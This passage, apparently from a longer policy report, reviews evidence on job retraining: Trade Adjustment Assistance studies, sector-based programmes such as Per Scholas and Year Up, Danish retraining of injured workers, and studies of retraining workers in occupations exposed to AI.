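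The two main studies of the scheme reached opposite conclusions. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates carried out the earlier one for the Department of Labor. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits but had not joined the scheme, and followed both groups for four years. According to Hyman, the results were mostly negative, and the scheme had little effect on whether people were working or studying.

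Hyman used the way the department assigns petitions instead of matching. Each petition goes to an investigator, usually the one with the lightest caseload, and some investigators approve far more petitions than others. If two similar clothing factories close in the same month, one petition may go to an investigator who approves eight cases in ten and the other to one who approves five in ten. Nothing the workers did caused that difference, so comparing large numbers of them is close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery.

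Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of their other cases they had approved. Being assigned an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a petition's chance of approval by about 6 points. Some investigators specialised in particular industries, so Hyman compared cases within narrow industries, and also adjusted for each investigator's experience. After these adjustments, leniency was almost unrelated to workers' pay or background before the layoff.

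Approved and rejected workers differed within industries before the layoff, so simply comparing their average earnings would have been misleading. In textiles, for example, the pay of workers who later won approval was already falling faster, while in other industries approved workers had been earning more to begin with. The overall averages hide these differences. They look much the same for both groups before and after the layoff, which suggests that the scheme did nothing.

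Using census records on about 300,000 displaced workers, Hyman found that those with approved petitions earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than similar workers without approval, even though they gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, workers in the scheme were about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to a different local labour market. The Census Bureau's later edition of the paper, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), reports the same findings.

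The yearly gain shrank until, after ten years, approved and rejected workers earned the same. Hyman thinks the skills went out of date. Gains faded only in states where training was short, and most trainees took vocational courses shorter than a college degree. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs people most often trained for included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Several of the office jobs have since become much scarcer.

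For the forty-year-old in the first section, who loses about $265,000 by retirement, a gain of $50,000 would replace nearly a fifth of the loss. She earned more before her layoff than most of the workers in Hyman's sample, so for many of them the share would be larger. The gain is about as much as the government spends on two years of training and benefits. Hyman estimates the rate of return at between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, depending on the assumptions, and regards that as a lower bound. Many workers at approved plants never used the scheme, which lowers the measured gain, and some who did might otherwise have claimed disability benefits. The calculation also counts unemployment payments as a cost, but they move money from taxpayers to workers, so the return to the country as a whole should be higher.

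### Why the two trade studies disagree

Timing explains part of the difference. The workers in the 2012 study lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. The matched comparison group could look for work at once, while the economy was still growing. Those who trained for two or three years finished in the worst recession since the 1930s, and the study stopped following them soon afterwards. Hyman's petitions span two decades, so many of his workers finished their courses in ordinary times. A four-year study also captures most of the cost of a two-year course but little of the benefit.

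The studies also use different comparison groups. Matching cannot account for things that no record shows, such as whether a worker had a job lined up or a relative who was hiring. Workers with such prospects have less reason to spend two years in a classroom, so those who enrol may be the ones who would have struggled anyway. Matching would then make the scheme look less effective than it is. Hyman avoided this by comparing everyone laid off from approved plants with everyone laid off from rejected ones, whether or not they enrolled.

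Hyman's study is the better guide to whether the scheme raised earnings, but it estimates the effect only for workers with borderline cases, whose approval depended on which investigator they drew. The sample leans towards stand-alone manufacturing plants in rural areas, leaves out people who had earned more than $50,000 a year, and covers only 24 states and the District of Columbia, with Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin missing. Workers also got extended benefits along with the training, which might have led some of them to better jobs by letting them search for longer. Hyman found no sign that people used the benefits to put off looking for work, and attributes the lasting part of the gain to the training.

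### Gains that take years to appear

Reviews of many studies show the same slow start. Card, Kluve and Weber's earlier review covered 97 evaluations from 1995 to 2007. As Hyman summarises it, training often looked useless in the short term but had positive effects in the medium term. Their later review, *What Works?* (2018), covered more than 200 evaluations worldwide. Average effects on employment were close to zero in the first year after a programme and grew over the next two or three. Programmes that taught skills had the largest later gains. Women and people who had been out of work for a long time gained more than others, and programmes were more likely to work in a recession.

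That last result is consistent with the account of the 2012 trade study. People give up less by studying during a recession, because few jobs are available. The trainees in the 2012 study instead trained while jobs were plentiful and looked for work when they were not.

Averages over so many programmes are only a rough guide, because many of the evaluations were not randomised, and a trainee in Denmark takes a different course from one in Ohio and gets more support. The timing of the gains still matters for interpreting the trial of the 1998 programme. If training usually takes two or three years to produce gains, a study that follows people for 30 months, starting before most of them have begun a course, may end just as the gains start to appear. However, Mathematica also had three years of employers' records, and the gain in the third year was tiny.

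Longer courses seem to produce more lasting gains. Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch, in *Long-Run Effects of Public Sector Sponsored Training in West Germany* (2011), followed unemployed people who trained in the 1990s for more than seven years. Every type of programme reduced employment at first, and the benefits took about four years to show. Courses lasting about two years raised the chance of having a job by more than 10 percentage points, and the gain seemed to last. But those trainees first went through a long spell of working much less than similar people who were looking for jobs. The study relied on matching, so it is open to the same doubts as the 2012 trade study. Still, its finding agrees with Hyman's that gains faded only where training was short.

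Earnings gains also vary with what a course teaches. In the study of 65,000 displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of technical courses, such as health care, skilled trades, maths or science, raised men's earnings by about 14 percent and women's by 29 percent. Less technical courses added little or nothing.

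The average gain for women would bring back about $4,700 of the $12,000 a year that the same forty-year-old lost when she was laid off. A year of technical courses would bring back more than $10,000. But some people who sign up for a year of chemistry don't pass it, and those who choose it may differ from those who don't in ways that Jacobson and colleagues could not fully correct for.

The closest parallel to Hyman's study comes from Denmark, where job centres assign unemployed people to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers send many more people on courses than others do. *What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2023) used those differences and found that classroom training raised employment by about a quarter two years after the job loss. An ordinary statistical comparison of trained and untrained people made the courses look much worse, because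 the people sent on them had poorer prospects. The gains came from people who finished their courses, many of whom changed occupation, and were largest for workers whose old jobs were the kind companies were moving abroad.

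## The programmes with the largest gains, and whom they help

A few programmes have raised pay far more than ordinary public training, and for longer. Most are American sector-based programmes, which community organisations first started in the late 1980s. The other large gain was in Denmark, among injured tradesmen who went to university. Both approaches moved people into better-paid kinds of work, but so far they have served small and rather unusual groups.

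### How sector-based training works

Per Scholas, a non-profit that started in the Bronx, trains low-paid and unemployed adults for jobs in information technology (IT), such as help-desk technician. Staff first screen applicants for people who can finish the course and do well in the work, and turn away anyone who could easily find a job without the training. In one trial, applicants needed a high-school diploma and tenth-grade reading and maths. Some other programmes accept sixth-grade skills, and some require a drug test, according to *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021). Having to attend interviews and sessions before enrolment probably screens for motivation as well.

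Trainees take a 15-week course leading to certificates that IT employers recognise, and local employers advise on what it teaches. In the early 2000s Per Scholas mostly taught computer repair and refurbishment, but ten years later it had moved to a wider range of IT skills because employers wanted them. Trainees also practise interviews and get help with their CVs, and staff use their contacts at local firms to find openings. In the version that researchers have followed longest, coaches kept in touch with graduates after they were hired, pointed out opportunities to advance, and helped those who lost a job to find another quickly. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) puts the cost at about $8,000 a person in 2025 dollars. Arnold Ventures is a philanthropy that paid for the long-term follow-ups.

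Screening does not by itself inflate the results of the randomised trials, because applicants are screened before the lottery and the control group passed the same tests. However, the trials measure the effects on people whom Per Scholas would accept, and provide little evidence about the people it turns away.

### What the trials found

The broadest test of one common model was WorkAdvance, which the non-profit research group MDRC helped design and then evaluated. Per Scholas and three other organisations ran the programme. Between June 2011 and June 2013, a lottery offered places to about half of 2,564 applicants, who had low family incomes and were unemployed or earning less than $15 an hour. Those not selected could still use any other training in their area.

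Winning a place at the WorkAdvance providers raised the share of people who took any training by 21 to 27 percentage points, compared with nine points for access to voucher-funded courses in the trial of the 1998 public programme. Some of the difference in results between the two trials may be due to the larger gap in training between the groups in WorkAdvance.

*Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022) reports each provider's results in the seventh year. The gains are averages over everyone who won a place, including those who never finished a course.

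| Provider | Trained people for | Extra earnings in year 7 | Larger than chance would explain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | $4,844 (14%) | Yes |
| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | Clearing up pollution, pest control | $2,534 (10%) | No |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | $886 (5%) | No |
| Madison Strategies Group, Oklahoma | Transport, manufacturing | $353 (2%) | No |
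| All four | | $1,909 (8%) | Yes |

In the second year, by contrast, the other three providers had all raised earnings by at least 12 percent, while St. Nicks Alliance had barely raised them. Its trainees began to earn slightly more than the comparison group in the fourth year. Madison Strategies Group's gain in the second and third years had disappeared by the seventh. Across all four providers, the gain fell from 14 percent in the second year to 8 percent in the seventh. The programmes were cheap enough that even the modest early gains covered their costs at three of the four providers within five years.

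An earlier trial tested three well-established programmes, including Per Scholas, with 1,014 people. In the second year, participants earned 29 percent more than the control group, and each programme raised earnings by at least 27 percent. The trial stopped after two years, so it cannot show whether the gains lasted.

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, takes much longer, supporting people through one to three years of full-time study at community colleges, mostly for health-care jobs such as nursing. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term 9- and 11-year earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*, researchers randomly assigned 410 low-income adults to QUEST or a control group between 2006 and 2008. The QUEST group earned slightly less than the control group for two years, while they studied. They earned 21 percent more by the sixth year, and Katz and colleagues report gains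 of 18 percent in the ninth year and 15 percent in the eleventh. QUEST itself spent about $10,500 a person, in addition to the colleges' teaching costs. The extra earnings probably passed QUEST's own costs only in about the ninth year.

Year Up produced the largest gain, among people aged 18 to 24 who were not in full-time work or education. Participants spend six months in classes on IT, finance and office skills, then six months as interns, often at large companies. They receive a weekly allowance to help with living costs. The trial covered 2,544 people in eight cities, and in the seventh year those offered a place earned $8,251, or 30 percent, more than the control group, according to Arnold Ventures' summary of the Year Up trial (2026). Year Up costs about $28,290 a person, and employers pay 59 percent of that in return for the interns. The gain was 41 percent in the third year, but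 young people's pay usually rises quickly, so a steady gain in dollars becomes a smaller percentage.

### Ten years of Per Scholas

MDRC followed the Per Scholas applicants for ten years, longer than in almost any other American training trial. These are the later results as Arnold Ventures reports them, with dollar figures not adjusted for inflation.

| Year after the lottery | Offered a place | Control group | Gain | Larger than chance would explain? |
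| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 (14%) | Yes |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 (15%) | Yes |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 (6%) | No |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 (5%) | No |
| All ten years | $304,500 | $262,500 | $42,000 (16%) | Not tested |

Over the decade, people offered a place earned about $42,000 more on average, for a course that cost $5,754 at the time. That is an excellent return even if the earnings gain never comes back.

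The gap closed in the ninth year because the control group caught up. Its average pay rose by about $3,500 that year, while the trainees' rose by about $500. For most people, the ninth and tenth years fell during the pandemic and the hiring boom after it, when employers were short of staff for many jobs that need no certificate, so the narrowing may be partly due to timing. It may also be noise, because people's earnings spread out as they get older, which makes averages less precise. The published figures imply that the true effect in year ten could be anywhere from a loss of about $3,600 to a gain of about $7,500, a range that includes both no gain and one as large as in year seven.

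The simplest reading is that the gain faded, as it did for many workers in Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, though it took longer.

### Why these programmes raise pay

Sector-based programmes do little to raise the number of people in work. At Per Scholas, the effect on employment was close to zero from the fifth year on. Trainees earned more because they had better jobs.

Katz and colleagues used the WorkAdvance data to work out how that happened. Two years after the lottery, 45 percent of those offered a place had their latest job in the industry the provider trained for, compared with 21 percent of the control group. Their occupations paid $4,789 a year more on average than the control group's, and at Per Scholas the difference was $12,600. Providers whose target industry paid well had large gains. At St. Nicks Alliance, people in the target industry worked for businesses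 that paid about the same as everyone else's, which probably explains its poor start.

Researchers agree less about why trainees could not have got these jobs by themselves. Katz and colleagues consider several explanations. Employers may teach too few skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker away and get the benefit. A programme that fills this gap should produce gains that last. Alternatively, programme staff may spot a shortage early, in which case their trainees should earn a premium that fades as other people learn the same skills. Or the course may matter little, and trainees may mainly need an introduction to employers who would otherwise overlook them.

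In 2021 Katz and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, because the gains had lasted for at least five years in every programme with a long follow-up. The later Per Scholas results weaken that argument, since a premium that disappears after eight years looks like the result of a shortage that ended.

The evidence that the course itself matters is also thin. Two of the WorkAdvance providers at first sent some people straight into jobs without training, but stopped when those people ended up in low-paid work. Later applicants, nearly all of whom trained first, gained more than earlier ones over the next few years, but chance could explain the difference. By the seventh year their advantage had gone, and Kanengiser and Schaberg are not sure why.

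The kind of skill a programme teaches affects a worker's bargaining power as well as her pay. If the payroll clerk from the first section earns a certificate that many clinics accept, she can bargain with her employer because she could move to another clinic. If one company designs the course around its own equipment, she may earn more but be unable to use her new skills elsewhere. Katz and colleagues warn that such courses could increase the employer's bargaining power, and even hold down pay for other people in similar jobs. An employer-designed course is therefore a good sign only when several employers take part.

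### Injured workers who took degrees in Denmark

*Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studies Danish workers who could no longer do their old job because of an accident at work. It uses a quirk of the education rules that lets a carpenter go straight into a bachelor's degree in construction architecture but requires a blacksmith to complete three years of high school first. Most of the workers chose their trade at about sixteen, on average 27 years before they were hurt, so hardly anyone can have chosen it with an injury in mind.

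The longer version of the study, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023), compares injured craft workers whose trade gave access to a degree with those whose trade did not, weighting the second group to match the first on things like age, health and schooling. Among workers over 55, who almost never enrol whatever their trade, the two groups fared alike after an injury. That suggests access to education, rather than something else about carpenters, explains the difference among younger workers.

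Ten years after the accident, about ten more people in every hundred had started a degree in the group with access than in the group without it. The group with access also earned more on average, by about 10 percent of pre-accident earnings. If access helped only the people who started a degree because of it, they gained on average roughly a full pre-accident wage. These workers would otherwise have ended up on disability benefits. After the degree, about 80 percent found work, and those who did earned 25 percent more than before the accident.

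The 25 percent figure is a before-and-after comparison, and ten years of ordinary pay rises would account for a good part of it. The retrained workers earned only about 5 percent more than similar workers who had never been injured, and chance could explain that difference. More impressively, people who had lost their trade caught up with people who had kept theirs, which most displaced workers in the studies in the first section never did.

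The retraining took a lot of time and money. The degrees lasted three to four years, and many workers were studying for most of the first six years after the accident. Tuition was free, and workers on the main support scheme got about $2,700 a month while they studied, the same as disability benefit and between half and four-fifths of their old pay. Too few workers took short courses for the study to measure how well those would have worked.

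The government got its money back four times over. That return depends on what would have happened without the retraining. A Dane who leaves disability benefits for a good job stops receiving a payment that would have lasted until retirement and starts paying tax on a salary. A laid-off American would more often have found another job at lower pay. Sending her to university for four years might still be worthwhile, but the government would save much less.

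The degree also had to lead to jobs the worker could still do. Injured nursing assistants could enter a nursing degree, but many nursing jobs involve the same lifting, and access to the degree did not improve their chances of work. Workers who succeeded moved to less physical jobs in the same industry, where they could use what they already knew. Humlum pointed out in the American Economic Association article *Rebuilding careers* (2025) that none of them switched to programming.

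In Chicago Booth Review's *Reskilling Programs Help Injured Workers and Their Partners*, Humlum says that the lessons from these findings extend to workers displaced by AI. The parallel is only partial, because injury took away these men's physical strength but left desk work open to them, whereas AI may displace people from desk work.

### Effects on health and families

A follow-up study, *Reskilling and Resilience* (Humlum and Plato, 2025), looked at how the degrees affected the mental health of injured craft workers and their partners. The Rockwool Foundation, a Danish research funder, published it as a report in May 2026. The sample was 4,008 men who had lost an average of 35 percent of their earning capacity, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

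Between 10 and 15 percent of the injured men started taking antidepressants, although their injuries were purely physical. While the students were in class, the share taking them was about five percentage points lower in the group with access to a degree. Since 11 percent of that group enrolled, Humlum and Plato calculate that retraining prevented one case of depression for every two or three people who enrolled.

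That is a very large effect, and it is possible only if the people who enrolled were at about three times the average risk. They may have been, since they were heading for a lifetime on disability benefits. But the calculation also assumes that access did nothing for the 89 percent who never enrolled, and knowing they had a way back to work could have given them some comfort.

Most of the men's benefit came while they were studying, before they earned anything extra. It had largely gone once they were settled in new jobs, but their partners' benefit lasted. About 7 percent of partners started taking antidepressants when the injured man had no access to a degree, compared with 2 percent when he did. When the man could retrain, partners were also more likely to keep working, but couples separated slightly more often, perhaps because a partner who was no longer needed as a carer felt free to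 leave.

Humlum and Plato value these side effects at $224,000 for each person who retrained, which adds 83 percent to the gain in the worker's own earnings. The estimate depends on the price put on a year of good mental health, so the exact figure means little. But studies that count only pay probably understate how much a good course benefits a household. They may also miss the risk that a course lifts people's spirits for a few years without leading to a job.

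### Who takes part, and who gains

Unlike most people in these trials, the forty-year-old from the first section has had a well-paid job and lost it, and her earnings have fallen from $48,000 to $36,000. The average WorkAdvance participant was in their early thirties. People in the earlier Per Scholas trial had earned $10,833 in the year before it, and those in the QUEST trial $13,323. Nearly all participants had finished high school or an equivalent, and few had a degree.

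If she gained as much as a typical Per Scholas applicant did in year seven, the extra $5,100 would make up more than 40 percent of her yearly loss. But the programme might not accept her, since it turns away people who could easily find work without it. Even if it did, she might gain less, because a decent wage for an IT technician is a big step up for someone who has only had casual jobs, but not for someone who used to earn more.

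WorkAdvance's results suggest that a programme like this may do less for people with steadier careers than for those who have lost touch with the labour market. Participants who had been out of work for between one and six months gained about $3,200 in the seventh year, and those out of work for longer gained about $2,800. People who were employed when they applied, or had been out of work for less than a month, had no significant gain. However, the differences between these groups were small enough to be due to chance.

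Age affects who enrols even when study is free. Of the injured Danes, about 30 percent of those in their twenties and thirties took a degree, but only 7 percent of those in their forties and almost nobody over fifty. Older workers have less time to earn back the cost of a degree, but they should be able to earn back the cost of a 15-week course more easily. Someone on $36,000 loses about $10,400 in pay while taking the course, and the funder spends another $8,000. A gain of $5,000 a year would cover both in under four years, so the course could suit a fifty-five-year-old. However, the trials mostly enrolled much younger people, so it is unclear whether a fifty-five-year-old would gain that much.

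How much men and women gain from retraining depends mostly on the kind of work. Men made up 87 percent of the Per Scholas trial and women 88 percent of the QUEST trial, and both groups gained. Year Up raised pay for both sexes, and according to Abt Global's *Impacts of workforce training on school-work sequences*, it opened technology careers to women as well as men. In Denmark, the craft workers who benefited were nearly all men, and the care workers who did not were mostly women. The physical demands of nursing explain this difference better than sex does.

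WorkAdvance seemed to help people with degrees more, but Per Scholas had both the best programme and the most participants with degrees, so the effect of education is harder to separate from the quality of the programme. Black and Hispanic participants both gained, and Hispanic participants gained about $5,800, or 20 percent, in year seven. The differences between ethnic groups could be due to chance.

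Most people who started training finished it, and the programmes differed more in how many people started. In both Per Scholas trials, 78 percent of those offered a place completed the training, and over 80 percent of the injured Danes who started a degree finished it. Among people who took a course in the trial of the 1998 public programme, about one in five left without finishing.

### What happens when programmes expand

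Attempts to copy the best programmes have had mixed results. Per Scholas had been running most of its programme since 1998 when WorkAdvance began, while the other three providers had to build much of theirs, and some parts took more than a year. Madison Strategies Group was new to Tulsa and learned only with time that many of its courses did not suit local jobs. It has since dropped all but two of the classes it taught during the trial and set up preparatory courses, because so many local people failed the screening.

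Other programmes with an industry focus have done worse. In the federal study that included Year Up, none of the other programmes had raised earnings after three years, and neither had a large set of federally funded health-care courses for people on low incomes. The gains of 12 to 34 percent reported by Katz and colleagues come from eight programmes, some of which researchers chose to test because they already had a good reputation. A government that paid for a thousand new programmes should expect results closer to the average WorkAdvance provider's than to Per Scholas's.

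Year Up raised pay at nearly all of its eight sites, which shows that a programme can succeed in more than one place. But each trainee needs a six-month internship that an employer is willing to pay for. Per Scholas has expanded to six sites, and a trial outside New York is under way. Both Per Scholas trials with good results so far were in the Bronx.

A million places at Per Scholas's price would cost about $8 billion, roughly what the federal government spent on Pell grants for occupational courses in a single year. It would be much harder to find a million people who pass the screening, enough staff who know local employers well, and a million vacancies than to raise the money.

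Without those vacancies, trainees would take some jobs from other workers, which would cancel some of the gains. The trials cannot measure this crowding out because they compare only winners and losers of the lottery. Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment in which young people who got job search assistance took a substantial number of jobs from those who did not, but only where unemployment was high. They expect less crowding out from sector-based programmes, which aim at growing industries, and they think workers who lose out to trainees would usually be qualified for similar jobs. That is reasonable for programmes of the present size.

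Humlum and colleagues estimate that about a third of injured workers in Denmark could take a degree with benefits to society that exceed the costs, three times as many as now do. The gap is widest among people in their forties. Only about 6 percent of them retrain, although the subsidies would pay for themselves for 36 percent, and a typical worker on the borderline of enrolling gives up about $110,000 by not doing so.

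So few people in their forties enrolled that the researchers estimated most of this from younger workers, assuming that a year's gain from a degree varies in the same way at every age. If older students learn more slowly, or employers are less keen to hire them, the true figure is lower. The calculation also allows for the fall in wages that more graduates competing for the same jobs might cause. The estimated fall is small, partly because injured workers are a tiny part of the Danish workforce. Wages could fall further in a country that sent a large share of its displaced workers into the same few degrees.

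## Retraining workers in jobs that AI can do

None of the programmes described so far set out to help people whose work AI can do. The closest evidence comes from ordinary public retraining in the United States under the 1998 and 2014 acts. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) followed about 108,000 people who took funded courses and compared their pay with that of similar people who got only job search assistance. The researchers also sorted the trainees by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Benjamin Hyman also wrote the study of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

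The trainees left their programmes between 2012 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few of them could have lost a job to AI of that kind. Their results show whether former clerks and cashiers gained from retraining when employers were still hiring plenty of people for those jobs.

### How the study worked

The Department of Labor records each spell a person spends in a federal workforce programme, including about 1.67 million spells of training from 2012 to 2023. Some records give the occupation the person left, the one they trained for and the one they ended up in. They also give earnings for three quarters before the programme and three after. The average trainee was 39 and had been earning about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars. Nearly half of the trainees were in the stream for displaced workers.

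Hyman and colleagues mainly measured exposure with scores that Erik Brynjolfsson and others published in 2018. Seven people had judged how well machine learning suited each activity in an occupation by answering 23 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. As a check, they also used a 2024 measure of how many tasks a large language model could do in half the time or less. This measure gives half weight to tasks that would also need extra software.

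Occupations above the median on the main score count as highly exposed. The most common previous jobs among trainees from the most exposed fifth of occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Among those from the least exposed fifth, they were mover, forklift driver and packer. Most scores are close to 3.5, so many occupations are just above or below the cutoff. Moving the cutoff did not change the main pattern.

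A computer then matched each trainee with one of the 29 million people who had used the federal job search service. The two had to have left their programmes in the same year and come from the same broad group of occupations and the same fifth of the exposure scale. Among those who met these conditions, the computer picked the person closest in age, sex, race, schooling, location and other characteristics. For example, a receptionist in Ohio who finished a course in 2018 might be paired with a receptionist in Indiana who got only job search help that year.

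Past pay is a useful check on the matching, which did not use it. In the quarter before they entered, trainees from exposed jobs earned $10,687 on average, and their matches earned $10,813.

### What trainees gained

The table shows how much more trainees earned than their matches in the three quarters after leaving, in 2010 dollars.

| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter | Pay per quarter before training | Gain as a share of earlier pay |
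| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had left a more exposed job | $1,466 | $10,949 | 13% |
| Had left a less exposed job | $1,945 | $9,680 | 20% |
| Trained for a more exposed job | $1,039 | $11,530 | 9% |
| Trained for a less exposed job | $2,272 | $9,340 | 24% |

A 13 percent gain would be worth about $4,700 to the forty-year-old whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000, or about 40 percent of the annual pay she lost.

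Hyman and colleagues report that people who trained for "AI-intensive" jobs gained 29 percent less. That figure compares the $1,039 gained by everyone who trained for a more exposed job with the $1,466 gained by everyone who had left one, but many people belong to both groups. In a direct comparison, people who trained for more exposed jobs gained 54 percent less than people who trained for less exposed ones.

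A job counts as "AI-intensive" if AI could do much of it, whether or not anyone in the job uses AI, so someone who trains as an office clerk is moving into AI-intensive work. The result is therefore weak evidence of what AI skills are worth. It mostly shows that courses for office and similar jobs paid off less than courses for jobs such as lorry driving and practical nursing. People also chose their own courses, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people who chose each kind.

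In a revised version that runs to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Another edition of the paper gives $900 and $2,900. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

Most people in these programmes don't make such a move. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million spells of participation in federal workforce programmes between 2017 and 2023. Afterwards, 27 percent of people were in the same occupation as before and 45 percent in the same industry. On average, their new jobs involved about as much routine work as their old ones.

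These findings are compatible with Hyman's because only about 5 percent of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records received retraining. The rest mostly got help finding a job, which often leads back to familiar work. In Hyman's study, only a small share of trainees stayed in the same occupation. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine jobs were, not how exposed they were to AI, and they point out that a less routine job may be more exposed.

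### How far to trust these gains

Hyman and colleagues found much larger gains than the randomised trial of the same programme. In the trial, Mathematica estimated a gain of about $450 a quarter in the third year for people who took a funded course, and even that could be due to chance. The trial's participants entered in 2011–13, so the fairest comparison is with the $1,000 a quarter that Hyman and colleagues found before 2020, which is still more than twice as large. The two studies covered different populations, but the matched design that Hyman and colleagues used may also have inflated their results.

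The main sample includes only people with some earnings in all six quarters, so it leaves out any trainee or match who went a full quarter without work. This could bias the estimated gain in either direction. If courses helped people who would otherwise have stayed jobless to find low-paid work, those people would lower the trainees' average pay and hide some of the benefit. If courses left some people jobless, the sample would exclude the worst outcomes and overstate the gain.

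Hyman and colleagues found almost the same gains when they included zero earnings, which is reassuring. However, a sample that requires occupation codes may still miss many jobless people, because they have no occupation to record.

Only 22 percent of training spells have complete occupation codes, because local boards decide whether to report them. The other sample requirements leave about one in fifteen of all spells. The people in the sample resemble those with missing codes, at least in age, schooling and past pay.

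Anyone who wants a funded course needs a caseworker's approval. Hyman and colleagues think this makes enrolment partly a matter of luck, much as lenient and strict investigators did in Hyman's trade study. But their records do not identify the caseworkers, so they cannot compare lenient ones with strict ones. Caseworkers may instead approve the people who seem most likely to do well. Among trainees from exposed jobs, 30 percent were employed when they entered the programme, compared with 20 percent of their matches, which may mean the trainees had better prospects.

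The measured gains also leave out pay during the course. Trainees from exposed jobs spent almost six months longer in their programmes than their matches. A worker who gave up all her earlier pay for those months would lose about $20,800, and a gain of $1,466 a quarter would take about three and a half years to recover that. The real loss is probably smaller, because some trainees worked while they studied and some of their matches would have been out of work. But Hyman and colleagues followed earnings for only nine months after the programme, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted long enough to cover the loss.

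Labour market conditions may matter most. In the 2025 version, nearly all of the gain came from the most recent years, when employers were unusually short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when employers have to consider people they would normally turn away. Card, Kluve and Weber's review, however, found that programmes were more likely to work in a recession. If Hyman and colleagues are right, the $3,000 gain is a poor guide to what retraining would do after large layoffs, when many people with new certificates would compete for few openings.

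### The AI Retrainability Index

Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by how well their former workers move into more exposed work. For each old occupation, their index combines the new jobs that trainees took, using for each one the product

*E* × (*Y* − *Y*min) / (*Y*max − *Y*min)

where *E* is the rise in exposure from the old job to the new one, minus the same rise for the matches, and *Y* is the extra growth in pay compared with the matches. The fraction rescales pay so that the worst result in the data becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

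Because *Y* is rescaled, trainees who lost money can still raise their old occupation's score. If *Y* runs from a fall of 40 percent to a rise of 60 percent, a group that fell 10 percent behind its matches has a pay term of 0.3. That term is positive, so the group raises the score if it moved into more exposed jobs. A score can be negative only when trainees moved into less exposed work.

Legal occupations rank first because paralegals tended to move into jobs that are even more exposed to AI, such as insurance claims clerk. The health support group ranks 20th out of 23 because nursing assistants who became registered nurses raised their pay considerably while their exposure stayed the same. Office and administrative jobs rank 22nd, as many customer service representatives became lorry drivers or movers. People who want work that AI is unlikely to take might prefer the outcomes near the bottom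 of the ranking.

The claim that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable" comes from a simpler count of every occupation whose trainees did at least as well as their matches in both pay and exposure, so movers who became clerks help raise the total. Among occupations that were already highly exposed, the share was only 21 to 23 percent. Neither the index nor the count can show whether the new jobs will last, because both treat a move into work more exposed to AI as a success.

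### Who could cope with losing an exposed job

The ratings of workers' capacity to adapt described briefly in the first section come from a longer study by Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They scored 356 occupations on savings after debts, the share of workers aged 55 or over, local job density and transferable skills, then ranked them by the simple average of the four scores. A score of 75 means that the average worker in an occupation is better placed to adapt than 75 percent of American workers.

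Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, largely because professional workers have more savings. Another 6.1 million of the 37.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the whole workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity.

Three occupations account for more than 80 percent of the 6.1 million: 2.5 million general office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and 831,000 medical secretaries. Payroll clerks like the one in the first section score only 15. The share of workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. It is low in San Jose and Seattle.

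Two versions of Manning and Aguirre's study give different counts of highly exposed workers with low capacity. The abstract for a 2026 book chapter covers 300 occupations and gives 3.3 million, while the January 2026 working paper covers 356 and gives 6.1 million. GovAI, the research institute where Manning and Aguirre work, was still publishing the larger figure in November 2026. The smaller one probably comes from an earlier draft, so 6.1 million is the better one to use.

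However, the total is sensitive to small changes in scores. Office clerks score 22, just under the cut-off of 25, and a slightly different sample that put them at 26 would remove 2.5 million people from the total. The broader pattern is more robust. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index for 388 occupations from public data and reproduced the main finding.

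Savings help people to wait for a good job, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that they lead to higher pay in it. The skills measure has a more serious weakness. For occupation *i* it is

*T*ᵢ = Σⱼ *N*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *N*ⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ)

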